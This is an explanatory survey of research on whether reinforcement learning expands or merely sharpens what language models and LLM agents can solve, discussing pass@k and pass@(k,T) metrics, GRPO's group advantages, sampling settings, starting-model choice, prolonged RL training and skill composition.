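# Whether multi-turn reinforcement learning takes language-model agents beyond what their base models can reach by sampling

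## How the question is measured: attempts, turns and starting models

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. It may query a search engine, run code in a terminal or click through a website. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Success rates usually rise, but researchers disagree about what the rise consists of. It may be expansion, meaning that the trained agent solves tasks the starting model would not have solved in any reasonable number of tries. Or it may only be sharpening, in which the agent succeeds more often at tasks the starting model already solved occasionally.

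*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that if reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, the way forward is better exploration and better algorithms. If it only makes them more reliable at what the starting model can already do, that model sets the ceiling and money should go to pretraining. A rise in the ordinary success rate, say from 30% to 60%, fits either account. Telling them apart requires running the starting and trained models many times on the same tasks and, with agents, controlling how long each run may last.

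### One attempt, several turns

Zhai and colleagues use the example question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent with a search tool first looks up the film. The search engine returns a paragraph that names the director, and the program adds it to the model's input. On its second turn, the agent searches for the director's name, gets a paragraph with the nationality, and answers. The whole record of actions and observations is called a trajectory. A checker gives 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, without scoring the individual searches.

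Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a model on whole trajectories like this one, while single-turn reinforcement learning uses problems, typically in mathematics, that the model answers in one response without interacting with an environment.

Many of the relevant experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens from attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens from attempts with a negative advantage. The agent version in *What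 Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the environment's replies out of the calculation because the model did not write them.

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 1. A rare success therefore affects the model's update more than a common one does, provided that at least one attempt succeeds.

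If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward-driven part of the update is then exactly zero for that task. GRPO usually has a separate term that penalises drift from a reference model, which can still change the parameters but carries no information about how to solve the task. This zero update also means that GRPO cannot use the differences between failed attempts, even when some come closer to success than others. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts with a code interpreter, in which four ran out of space without calling the tool, a fifth stopped after a single failed call, and three worked through to the turn limit with a flawed program.

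If attempts are independent, a whole group of K attempts fails with probability (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% of groups of 16 fail entirely at a success rate of 10%, and 2.8% at 20%. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight fails entirely 92% of the time.

Cai and colleagues conclude that standard training has no effective way past the starting model's limits, because the tasks that most need new solutions give no signal. The algebra shows only that the model learns nothing directly from a task when every attempt at it fails. The model may still become able to solve such a task later. A training run usually returns to the same task, and over ten visits of eight attempts each, a task with a 1% success rate produces at least one success 55% of the time. All tasks also share one set of parameters, so what the model learns on an easier task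 can raise its success rate on a harder one enough for some attempts to succeed.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, made the measure standard. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Its chance of passing the tests on a single try varied widely between problems, and for three of them it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex would almost always fail the last of these with one attempt, but a hundred attempts would solve it 39% of the time.

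Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts, count the successes c, and ask how often a random choice of k from those n would contain no success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts and C(n−c, k) ways to choose only failures, so the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 64 attempts, c = 2 successes and k = 16, the fraction is (48 × 47) / (64 × 63), or 0.56, so pass@16 is about 0.44. The combinatorial form has become the norm because the simpler estimate, which uses the observed success rate of 2/64 directly, is too low on average. In this example, the simpler estimate is 1 − (1 − 2/64)^16, or 0.40.

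When k = n, the formula gives each task a score of 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The average over a benchmark is then the share of tasks in the model's solved set, the tasks it solves at least once within the stated budget. Most claims about expansion rely on this right-hand end of the curve, where one lucky attempt can move a task from unsolved to solved.

A model can also get lucky by reaching a correct answer through bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by hand on grade-school mathematics problems that their pretrained model solved less than 5% of the time. Of the 25 such problems it solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Guessing matters less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and more for questions with few plausible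 answers, such as a person's nationality.

### Counting turns: pass@(k,T)

For agents, the number of turns allowed per attempt also matters. Zhai and colleagues introduced pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. The estimator stays the same, except that c now counts the successes under the limit T. In their search setting, T limits the number of searches, so at T = 0 the model answers from memory and the metric is ordinary pass@k.

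The budgets for attempts and turns are not interchangeable. If the agent gets one search per attempt on the question about Film X and does not know who directed the film, it can look up the director's name but then has no search left for the nationality. Each new attempt starts over without memory of the others, so 64 attempts can all find the name without any of them looking up the nationality. The agent could still guess the answer correctly, but guessing is much less likely to work in a task where the first command prints a random six-digit code that the second command needs. With one command per attempt, 64 attempts have about a 0.006% chance of guessing the code.

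With repeated attempts, a model can answer many two-step questions using only one search. On Zhai and colleagues' benchmark, the starting model solved 67 of 100 two-step questions with one search and 64 attempts, against 76 with two searches. For this benchmark, these results don't support their claim that no amount of re-sampling with one search can make up for the missing one. With no search the model solved 3, so it rarely knew the final answer outright. More likely, it sometimes knew or guessed the intermediate name and searched for that directly, or its query happened to match the second paragraph it needed, since each question's collection had only ten paragraphs.

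Zhu and colleagues handle the problem by calculating whether each task can be solved within the turn limit. In FrozenLake, a grid maze, this depends on the shortest path to the goal, so a maze that needs twelve moves can't be solved in ten, however many attempts the agent gets. In their programming tasks, the agent submits a complete program each turn, so every task can in principle be solved in one turn, and extra turns help only by letting the agent read test results and revise.

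Allowing more turns does not always help. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) never falls as the turn limit T grows, assuming that a successful attempt would have gone the same way under a higher limit. But in their data, the starting model's single-attempt success on one kind of question fell from 31.6% with two searches allowed to 18.6% with five. Zhu and colleagues state the number of remaining turns in the prompt, so the limit can directly affect the agent's behaviour. A fair comparison has to give the starting and trained models the same limit and the same information about it.

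### Two shapes of curve

A plot of pass@k against k compares the starting model with the trained model. If training has only sharpened the model, the trained curve begins well above the other and the two meet as k grows. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give a clear example from hard graph-colouring puzzles. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. If training has expanded the set of tasks the model can solve, the trained curve is still higher at the largest k. The curves can also cross, with the trained model ending below, which means it has lost more tasks than it gained. Yue and colleagues report this for single-turn training.

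The shape of a pass@k curve depends on the largest k plotted. The table below shows calculated pass@k values for two invented tasks. Training raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 50% on task A and from 0.01% to 10% on task B.

| | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, starting model | 5% | 96% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Task A, trained model | 50% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
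| Task B, starting model | 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Task B, trained model | 10% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |

A researcher who stops at 64 attempts would classify task A as sharpening and task B as expansion. With 65,536 attempts on the same models, they would classify both as sharpening. A claim of expansion therefore means little unless it states the number of attempts.

Averages can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. Wu and colleagues therefore sort tasks by whether both models, only the trained model, only the starting model, or neither model solves them. In one of their comparisons, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same.

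Some of this turnover is due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts. If the same model were run twice with 64 attempts each time, only one of the runs would solve such a task about half the time. The second run would therefore seem to have gained some tasks and lost others, even though the model hadn't changed. For this reason, a count of newly solved tasks is informative only when it is compared with the count of newly lost ones.

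### Why "never" needs a budget

With unlimited attempts and unrestricted sampling, any language model would eventually solve any task that has a solution within the turn limit. The model picks each token from a probability distribution, and the function that produces the distribution (the softmax) gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite text that the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability too. Zhai and colleagues formally define expansion as solving a task that the starting model would never solve, even as the number of attempts, k, goes to infinity. Taken literally, this definition makes expansion impossible under unrestricted sampling.

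Yue and colleagues also concede that, with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of drawing one particular 100-token answer this way is one in 10^500. Experimenters therefore choose a k that is large but feasible to run, and treat the result as a proxy for the limit.

Real evaluations, however, rarely sample without restriction, and the usual restriction makes some outputs impossible. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed as nucleus sampling, is meant to cut off the unreliable tail of the distribution. It keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and sets all others to zero. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*,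 note that such a threshold inevitably discards some legitimate tokens too. If every route to a solution passes through a discarded token, the model will never solve the task under those settings.

Top-p truncation can make an ordinary shift in probability look like a new ability. Suppose that at a decisive step the starting model gives 92% to a wrong action and 5% to the right one. With top-p at 0.9, only the wrong action can be sampled. If training moves the figures to 85% and 12%, both actions can be sampled, and the right one has about a 12% chance after rescaling. The model's probability for the right action rose from 5% to 12%, but in the evaluation the action went from impossible to possible. This could happen in the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, who train with top-p at 1.0 (no truncation) and evaluate at 0.9. Sampling the starting model again without truncation would show how much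 this matters.

Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, also affects pass@k at large k. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts help only if they differ. Testing the base and trained models at the same temperature can therefore put either one at a disadvantage.

A row of failures sets an upper bound on the success rate. If the true success rate is p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If all 64 attempts fail, the success rate is below about 4.6% with 95% confidence. The bound is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.15% for 2,048.

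A bound of 4.6% is loose, because a task with that success rate would produce at least one success in a single GRPO group of 16 about 53% of the time, which is enough for training to learn from. So when an agent solves a task that its starting model failed 64 times, training may well have amplified an ability the model already had. That explanation is harder to defend after 2,048 failures, although even those would not rule out a success rate of one in 700.

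### Small gains over many steps

The distinction grows on long tasks because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in a million attempts, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 12% of attempts. In 64 attempts, the weaker model will almost certainly fail every time and the stronger one is nearly sure to succeed at least once. The pass@k curves would then show a clear expansion, even though the weaker model already chose the right action half the time at every step.

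Zhu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results. In their terminal tasks, the trained model's individual actions had fairly ordinary probabilities under the starting model, but its complete successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained model than under the starting one. This comparison doesn't measure how unlikely the starting model was to succeed, because it covers only the exact text of those trajectories and other texts could solve the same tasks.

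The multiplication is also correct only if one wrong step ruins the whole task, but an agent can often notice an error and try again. If each of the 20 steps allows one retry at the same 50% rate, a step fails only a quarter of the time, and the whole task succeeds about once in 315 attempts instead of once in a million. Each attempt may then take up to 40 turns instead of 20. In this example, a larger T replaces an enormous k, so a tight turn limit can make a starting model look much less capable than it is.

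Whether a jump in success rate from one in a million to 12% counts as a new ability depends partly on definition. It is sharpening if one can run several million attempts, and expansion otherwise. For agents, the practical number of attempts is small, because each may take minutes and many calls to outside tools.

### Which model counts as the start

Papers on this subject usually call the model before reinforcement learning the "base model", whatever training it has already had. Some of these models have only been pretrained to predict text. Others have also been instruction-tuned to follow requests, or have gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example solutions or agent trajectories, often written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues start from pretrained models in mathematics and from instruction-tuned or fine-tuned ones in programming. Zhai and colleagues start from an instruction-tuned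 model. The "base model" in the main comparison of Wu and colleagues had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

The choice of starting model can determine whether training appears to expand what a model can do. A pretrained model may have the knowledge a task needs and still fail because it does not reliably write tool calls in the required format. If it gets the format right 80% of the time, it formats ten calls in a row correctly only 11% of the time. Training that only fixes the format would then bring a large gain, which could be mistaken for expansion at a modest k. Starting from an instruction-tuned model removes much of this effect, and a better prompt can too. Yue and colleagues gave their pretrained models no worked examples and saw them produce a good deal of unformatted or nonsensical text, though with enough samples the models also produced correct,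 well-formed solutions.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's output can make the contribution of reinforcement learning look larger than it is. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above the pretrained model it came from along the whole pass@k curve, which reinforcement learning alone had not achieved. If a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on expert trajectories, applies reinforcement learning, and then compares the result with the pretrained model, any newly solved tasks may be due to the fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues combine the two methods. In each of three rounds, they fine-tune on about 20 teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of what the model can solve, then run GRPO. Pass@256 rises by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowers it by 0.5. Because the training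 includes both methods, this comparison cannot attribute the gain to reinforcement learning alone.

To isolate what reinforcement learning contributes, an experimenter has to sample the exact model from which the run began. Even this can mislead when that model has been fine-tuned, because learning by imitation sometimes leaves a model unable to solve tasks it could solve before. Zhai and colleagues found that fine-tuning on expert trajectories shrank the set of their two-step search questions that the model could solve. Reinforcement learning might then recover tasks that the earlier pretrained or instruction-tuned model could already solve, and this would count as expansion relative to the fine-tuned model.

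## Single-turn reasoning models, with short and prolonged training

Researchers who study agents usually compare their results with a finding about models that answer in a single response. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning makes such models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the base models solve more problems when both get enough attempts. They found this in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

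### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues took most of their trained models from other groups. For mathematics, they compared the pretrained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that the open project SimpleRLZoo had trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong results on AIME24, the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each model usually made 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small ones such as AIME24.

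With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models on every mathematics benchmark. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by up to 30 points at one attempt but still fell behind with more attempts.

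In programming, the main trained model was CodeR1, trained with 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems. The image tests used a Qwen2.5 vision model trained on geometry problems with diagrams, and left out multiple-choice questions because their answers are easy to guess. The curves crossed in both areas.

The paper also reports its own training of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar ones held back for testing. The table gives the success rates, in percent, during the GRPO run.

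| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on the test problems and barely lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. After that, single-attempt success rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. The later steps mostly taught the model to solve its training problems, at the expense of some problems it could previously solve.

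Yue and colleagues say that starting models consistently win at large k, but their comparison of six training algorithms is less clear-cut. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the starting model at 256 attempts, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six also scored slightly higher on the 821 test problems. GRPO's figures come from step 150, before most of its decline. At that stage, the trained and starting models perform almost equally at large k, so training had sharpened the model without much reducing the range of problems it could solve.

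One suspected cause of the losses is that training makes a model's attempts too similar. In a test of this, raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the starting model's helped slightly at large k, but the model still trailed the starting model. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a training penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

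### Whether the trained models' solutions are new

Two averages can cross even if the trained model solves many problems that the starting model cannot, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 questions, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. That one could easily be chance, but it is an exception to the paper's summary that training does not enable the model to solve new problems.

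The paper also uses perplexity to test whether the starting model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives each token, so if every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. For two AIME24 problems, the paper samples 16 responses from the starting model and 16 from the trained one, and calculates the perplexity of all of them under the starting model. The trained model's responses fall in the lower part of the range of the starting model's own, which means that, per token, the starting model gives them about the same probability as its own more likely responses.

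This is weak evidence that training added nothing, because it covers only two problems and one rare step barely changes an average over tokens. If the starting model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.01% instead of 50%, the perplexity rises by less than 1%, but the model will write the solution 5,000 times less often.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, produced a model that stayed above its starting model at every k. Oat-Zero-7B did not, although it had the same pretrained ancestor, so the network's size or design does not explain the limit. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but the fine-tuned model led with 256 attempts, 66.9%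 to 55.2%. The number of solved questions stayed the same or rose on all six benchmarks after fine-tuning, but fell on four after DAPO. However, fine-tuning gave the model worked solutions, whereas DAPO only indicated whether its own answers were right.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A common objection to these comparisons is that a model with a thousand attempts can find the right answer by luck. The objection is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 64% of the questions within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Language models do not guess randomly, but the model with more varied wrong answers, usually the starting model, will get more right answers by luck.

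Yue and colleagues tried to remove easily guessed questions from AIME24. They asked the starting model to answer without any reasoning and discarded the questions it got right only occasionally. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much the same. They then read the correct responses to the hardest of these, the ones a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The starting model had solved seven, of which five had at least one response with valid reasoning and one more was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them with valid reasoning. The starting model can therefore reason its way to some very hard answers, but five questions against four is too small a difference to show that it still leads once lucky guesses are removed. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning does improve reasoning when the measure considers the reasoning as well as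 the final answer.

Guessing cannot explain why the curves also cross in programming.

### What the single-turn result says about agents

Yue and colleagues list the "absence of multi-turn agent-environment interactions" as one possible reason for the limit, along with poor exploration. In the training they studied, the model submits one answer and is graded once, so it cannot revise its work in response to feedback. They do not claim that their finding holds for agents.

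They explain this by contrasting language models with programs that learn Go, which can start from random moves and keep improving without an obvious ceiling. The space of possible texts is far too large for that, so a language model needs its pretraining to produce anything that earns a reward. But pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to what it learned in pretraining, and attempts far from that are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. They suggest that an agent acting in an environment could collect experiences beyond its pretraining, but they did not test the idea.

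### Training for longer on more kinds of problem

In May 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) does expand what a model can solve. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), they attributed the earlier losses to training that was too short and to starting models that pretraining had made too specialised. If so, mathematics would be a poor place to look for expansion, because the starting models had already been trained on so much of it.

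The Nvidia team set out its recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training set contained about 136,000 problems:

| Kind of problem | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | graded score |
| Science | 25,000 | right or wrong |
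| Programming | 24,000 | share of tests passed |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | graded score |

The graded rewards matter because a group of attempts with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal. If eight programs all fail, but one passes six of ten tests and the others pass two, GRPO can still favour the better attempt.

The team used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. Training used a high sampling temperature of 1.2, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and allowed larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. A small penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference model, which was initially the starting model. As the trained model diverged from it, this penalty came to dominate the updates, and progress slowed. The team therefore reset the reference policy from time to time, replacing it with a recent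 copy of the trained model and clearing the optimiser's memory of past updates. The penalty then held the model near that recent copy, so over many resets the model could move far from its starting point if that increased its rewards.

Training took eight successive runs. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored them. In later runs, the team added the instruction-following problems, penalised responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32, and finally doubled the permitted length to about 16,000 tokens.

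The whole process took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 500 hours. *Scaling Up RL* reports stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", which is hard to reconcile with that time. Each round involved 4,096 responses and four parameter updates. Even if every update counts as a step, 200,000 steps would leave 36 seconds per round to generate thousands of long responses, grade them and update the model. The number of rounds was probably in the thousands, still far more than the 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' own run.

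Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning because the starting model had trouble with the answer format. The instructions told it to put its answer between special tags, but it consistently put the answer in a box, as is usual in mathematics, and so was marked wrong even on simple arithmetic. A strict grader can reject thousands of correct answers to the same puzzle for this reason. On harder puzzles, including several about abstract patterns and games, the trained model often made little progress. The team suspected that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge, and suggested additional fine-tuning data.

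### Which tasks the longer training gained and lost

*Scaling Up RL* estimates success from 16 samples per problem, too few to test whether training lets a model solve problems its base model can't reach by sampling. Wu and colleagues tested this on two versions of the ProRL model, with up to 16,384 attempts per question, and also on several larger trained models. Four of the eight authors had also written the ProRL paper, so they were partly checking their own claim.

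| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost | Solved by both | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 2,400 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 | 437 |

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The ProRL models' 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be explained that way, so their net loss is real. The Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses could be due to chance.

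The 48 gained questions are the best candidates for expansion in single-turn training. The starting model failed at least 1,024 attempts at each of the 39 questions outside mathematics, which puts its success rate on them below about 0.3%. It failed at least 4,096 attempts at each of the nine mathematics questions, which puts its success rate on those below about 0.07%. For version 1, Wu and colleagues name three kinds of puzzle on which the trained model kept its lead up to the largest budget: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a box-moving task called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices.

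Version 2 was about equally likely to solve a question the starting model could not, whether or not the question was in mathematics. It solved 6.6% of the 136 mathematics questions that the starting model had left unsolved, and 5.5% of the 705 others. Newly solved questions make up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics and 0.7% of those within it, which seems to support the ProRL paper's view that expansion happens mainly outside mathematics, but the starting model had left far fewer mathematics questions unsolved. Version 2 also lost about 4% of the mathematics questions that the starting model had solved, and about 10% of the other questions it had solved.

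On nine kinds of puzzle, both models reached 100% pass@k at the largest number of attempts. The trained model needed fewer attempts but solved nothing extra. On three others (counting legs, working out family relationships and evaluating power functions), the trained model did better than the starting model with one attempt but worse with the most attempts. In leg counting, its success rate was 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, so on nearly all questions it either succeeded at once or never did. The starting model's rate rose from 4% to 40%.

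The trained model also did worse on AIME24, where version 1 solved 25 of 30 questions in 8,192 attempts and the starting model solved 28. This result is much less informative than the puzzle results because blind guessing would do just as well with that many attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models' final answers become less varied, even when their wording becomes more varied. Models with less varied answers get fewer questions right by luck.

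Training changed the probability that the model assigned to solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as measured by perplexity. These solutions became more probable on olympiad questions that the model solved only after training, and less probable on those it solved only before. On AIME24 questions that the model solved neither before nor after training, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 8.8 to 14.9, meaning that training had made them less probable.

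### Why training loses problems

Nguyen and colleagues tracked this process in two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on about 40,000 math problems. Average pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 training steps and kept falling. They attribute the decline to two effects that reinforce each other.

The first is interference between problems, which share one set of parameters. Suppose the model updates on response y to problem x. For a small learning rate η, the effect on another response y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

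change in log π(y′|x′) = η × K × A,

where π(y′|x′) is the probability of that response, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. K measures how far an adjustment that makes one response more likely also affects the other. If K is negative, rewarding a correct answer to the first problem makes the correct answer to the second less likely. Nguyen and colleagues found that, as training went on, the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions the starting model had written to other problems. The larger this effect was between two points in training, the more pass@128 fell.

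The second effect is that the model learns from its own attempts, so frequent solutions get most of the reinforcement. A correct solution that appears in three attempts out of ten receives 300 times as many updates as one that appears once in a thousand. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, but in a group of eight this is at most 2.6, which offsets little of the difference. Easy problems therefore account for most of the reinforcement, and through interference they make rare solutions to hard problems even less likely.

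On the Minerva benchmark, for example, training left the Qwen2.5-Math models unable to solve some questions they had previously solved by writing code. These models can reason either in code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at the start, so training made the models use it nearly everywhere, even though code had worked better on Minerva.

To counter both effects, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most probable response was wrong. They also replaced the usual drift penalty with one that penalises the model for making the starting model's own responses improbable. The table compares the resulting method, SELF, with ordinary GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are pass@1024 for the two AIME sets and pass@256 for the others, in percent.

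| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| MATH500 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Minerva | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, SELF scored above the starting model at the largest k in 9 of 12 comparisons, while GRPO did so in 2. Since SELF has no teacher, this is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning necessarily shrinks the set of problems a model can solve. The gains are modest, though, since 4.4 percentage points on a 30-question AIME set is little more than one question.

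### Old skills in new combinations

Another defence of reinforcement learning is that it can teach a model to combine skills the starting model already has. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately could learn to compute f(g(x)), which would let it solve new tasks without any new basic skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues make this case in a paper whose title begins *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), they found in a controlled artificial setting that training on composed problems can bring out new reasoning skills.

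Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, a solution is 2 × 3 + 7. Park and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and treated every branch as a smaller task. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and with tree shapes they had not been trained on. The models learned balanced trees first, and remained weak on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as 20 − (6 ÷ (5 − 2)).

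Training on separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained on pairs of mathematical skills but not on any problem that needed both. They often scored above 69% on each skill and still mostly failed when a problem combined the two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on individual skills may not prepare a model for composed tasks, although training on composed tasks improves the individual skills too.

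Even composed training problems do not always help. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small algebra tasks, each of which needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the model had first been fine-tuned on examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that the unprepared model almost never completed a long chain, so whole groups of attempts failed and GRPO had no successes to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' models may have combined skills often enough at the start for training to work.

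Outside artificial tasks, *Composition-RL* joined ordinary problems in pairs so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69% accuracy on three-part problems over eight attempts, compared with 40% when trained on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These results show that the combining skill carries over to longer chains, but not whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with a few thousand attempts. Because the success rates of successive steps multiply, learning to combine steps may be the most plausible way for a model to go beyond what its base model can reach in a realistic number of attempts.

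### Problems that training fixes early

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the starting model on problems that training had fixed. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 29 grade-school mathematics problems wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, and the trained version got them right. They sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem. It solved an average of 23.5% of them with one sample, 91% with 16, and all 29 within 64.

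These are clear cases of sharpening, but the way the problems were selected made that outcome likely. For a problem to be included, the starting model only had to fail it once, with its most probable answer, and it already solved these problems in about a quarter of its attempts. A search for expansion would have to start with problems that the model still fails after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

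In a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, much of the early gain came from formatting answers correctly. Du and colleagues graded every response twice, once requiring the prescribed format and once accepting the right answer in any form. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one problem about DVDs, the starting model worked out the right answer, 7, but failed the strict grading because it left off the answer tag.

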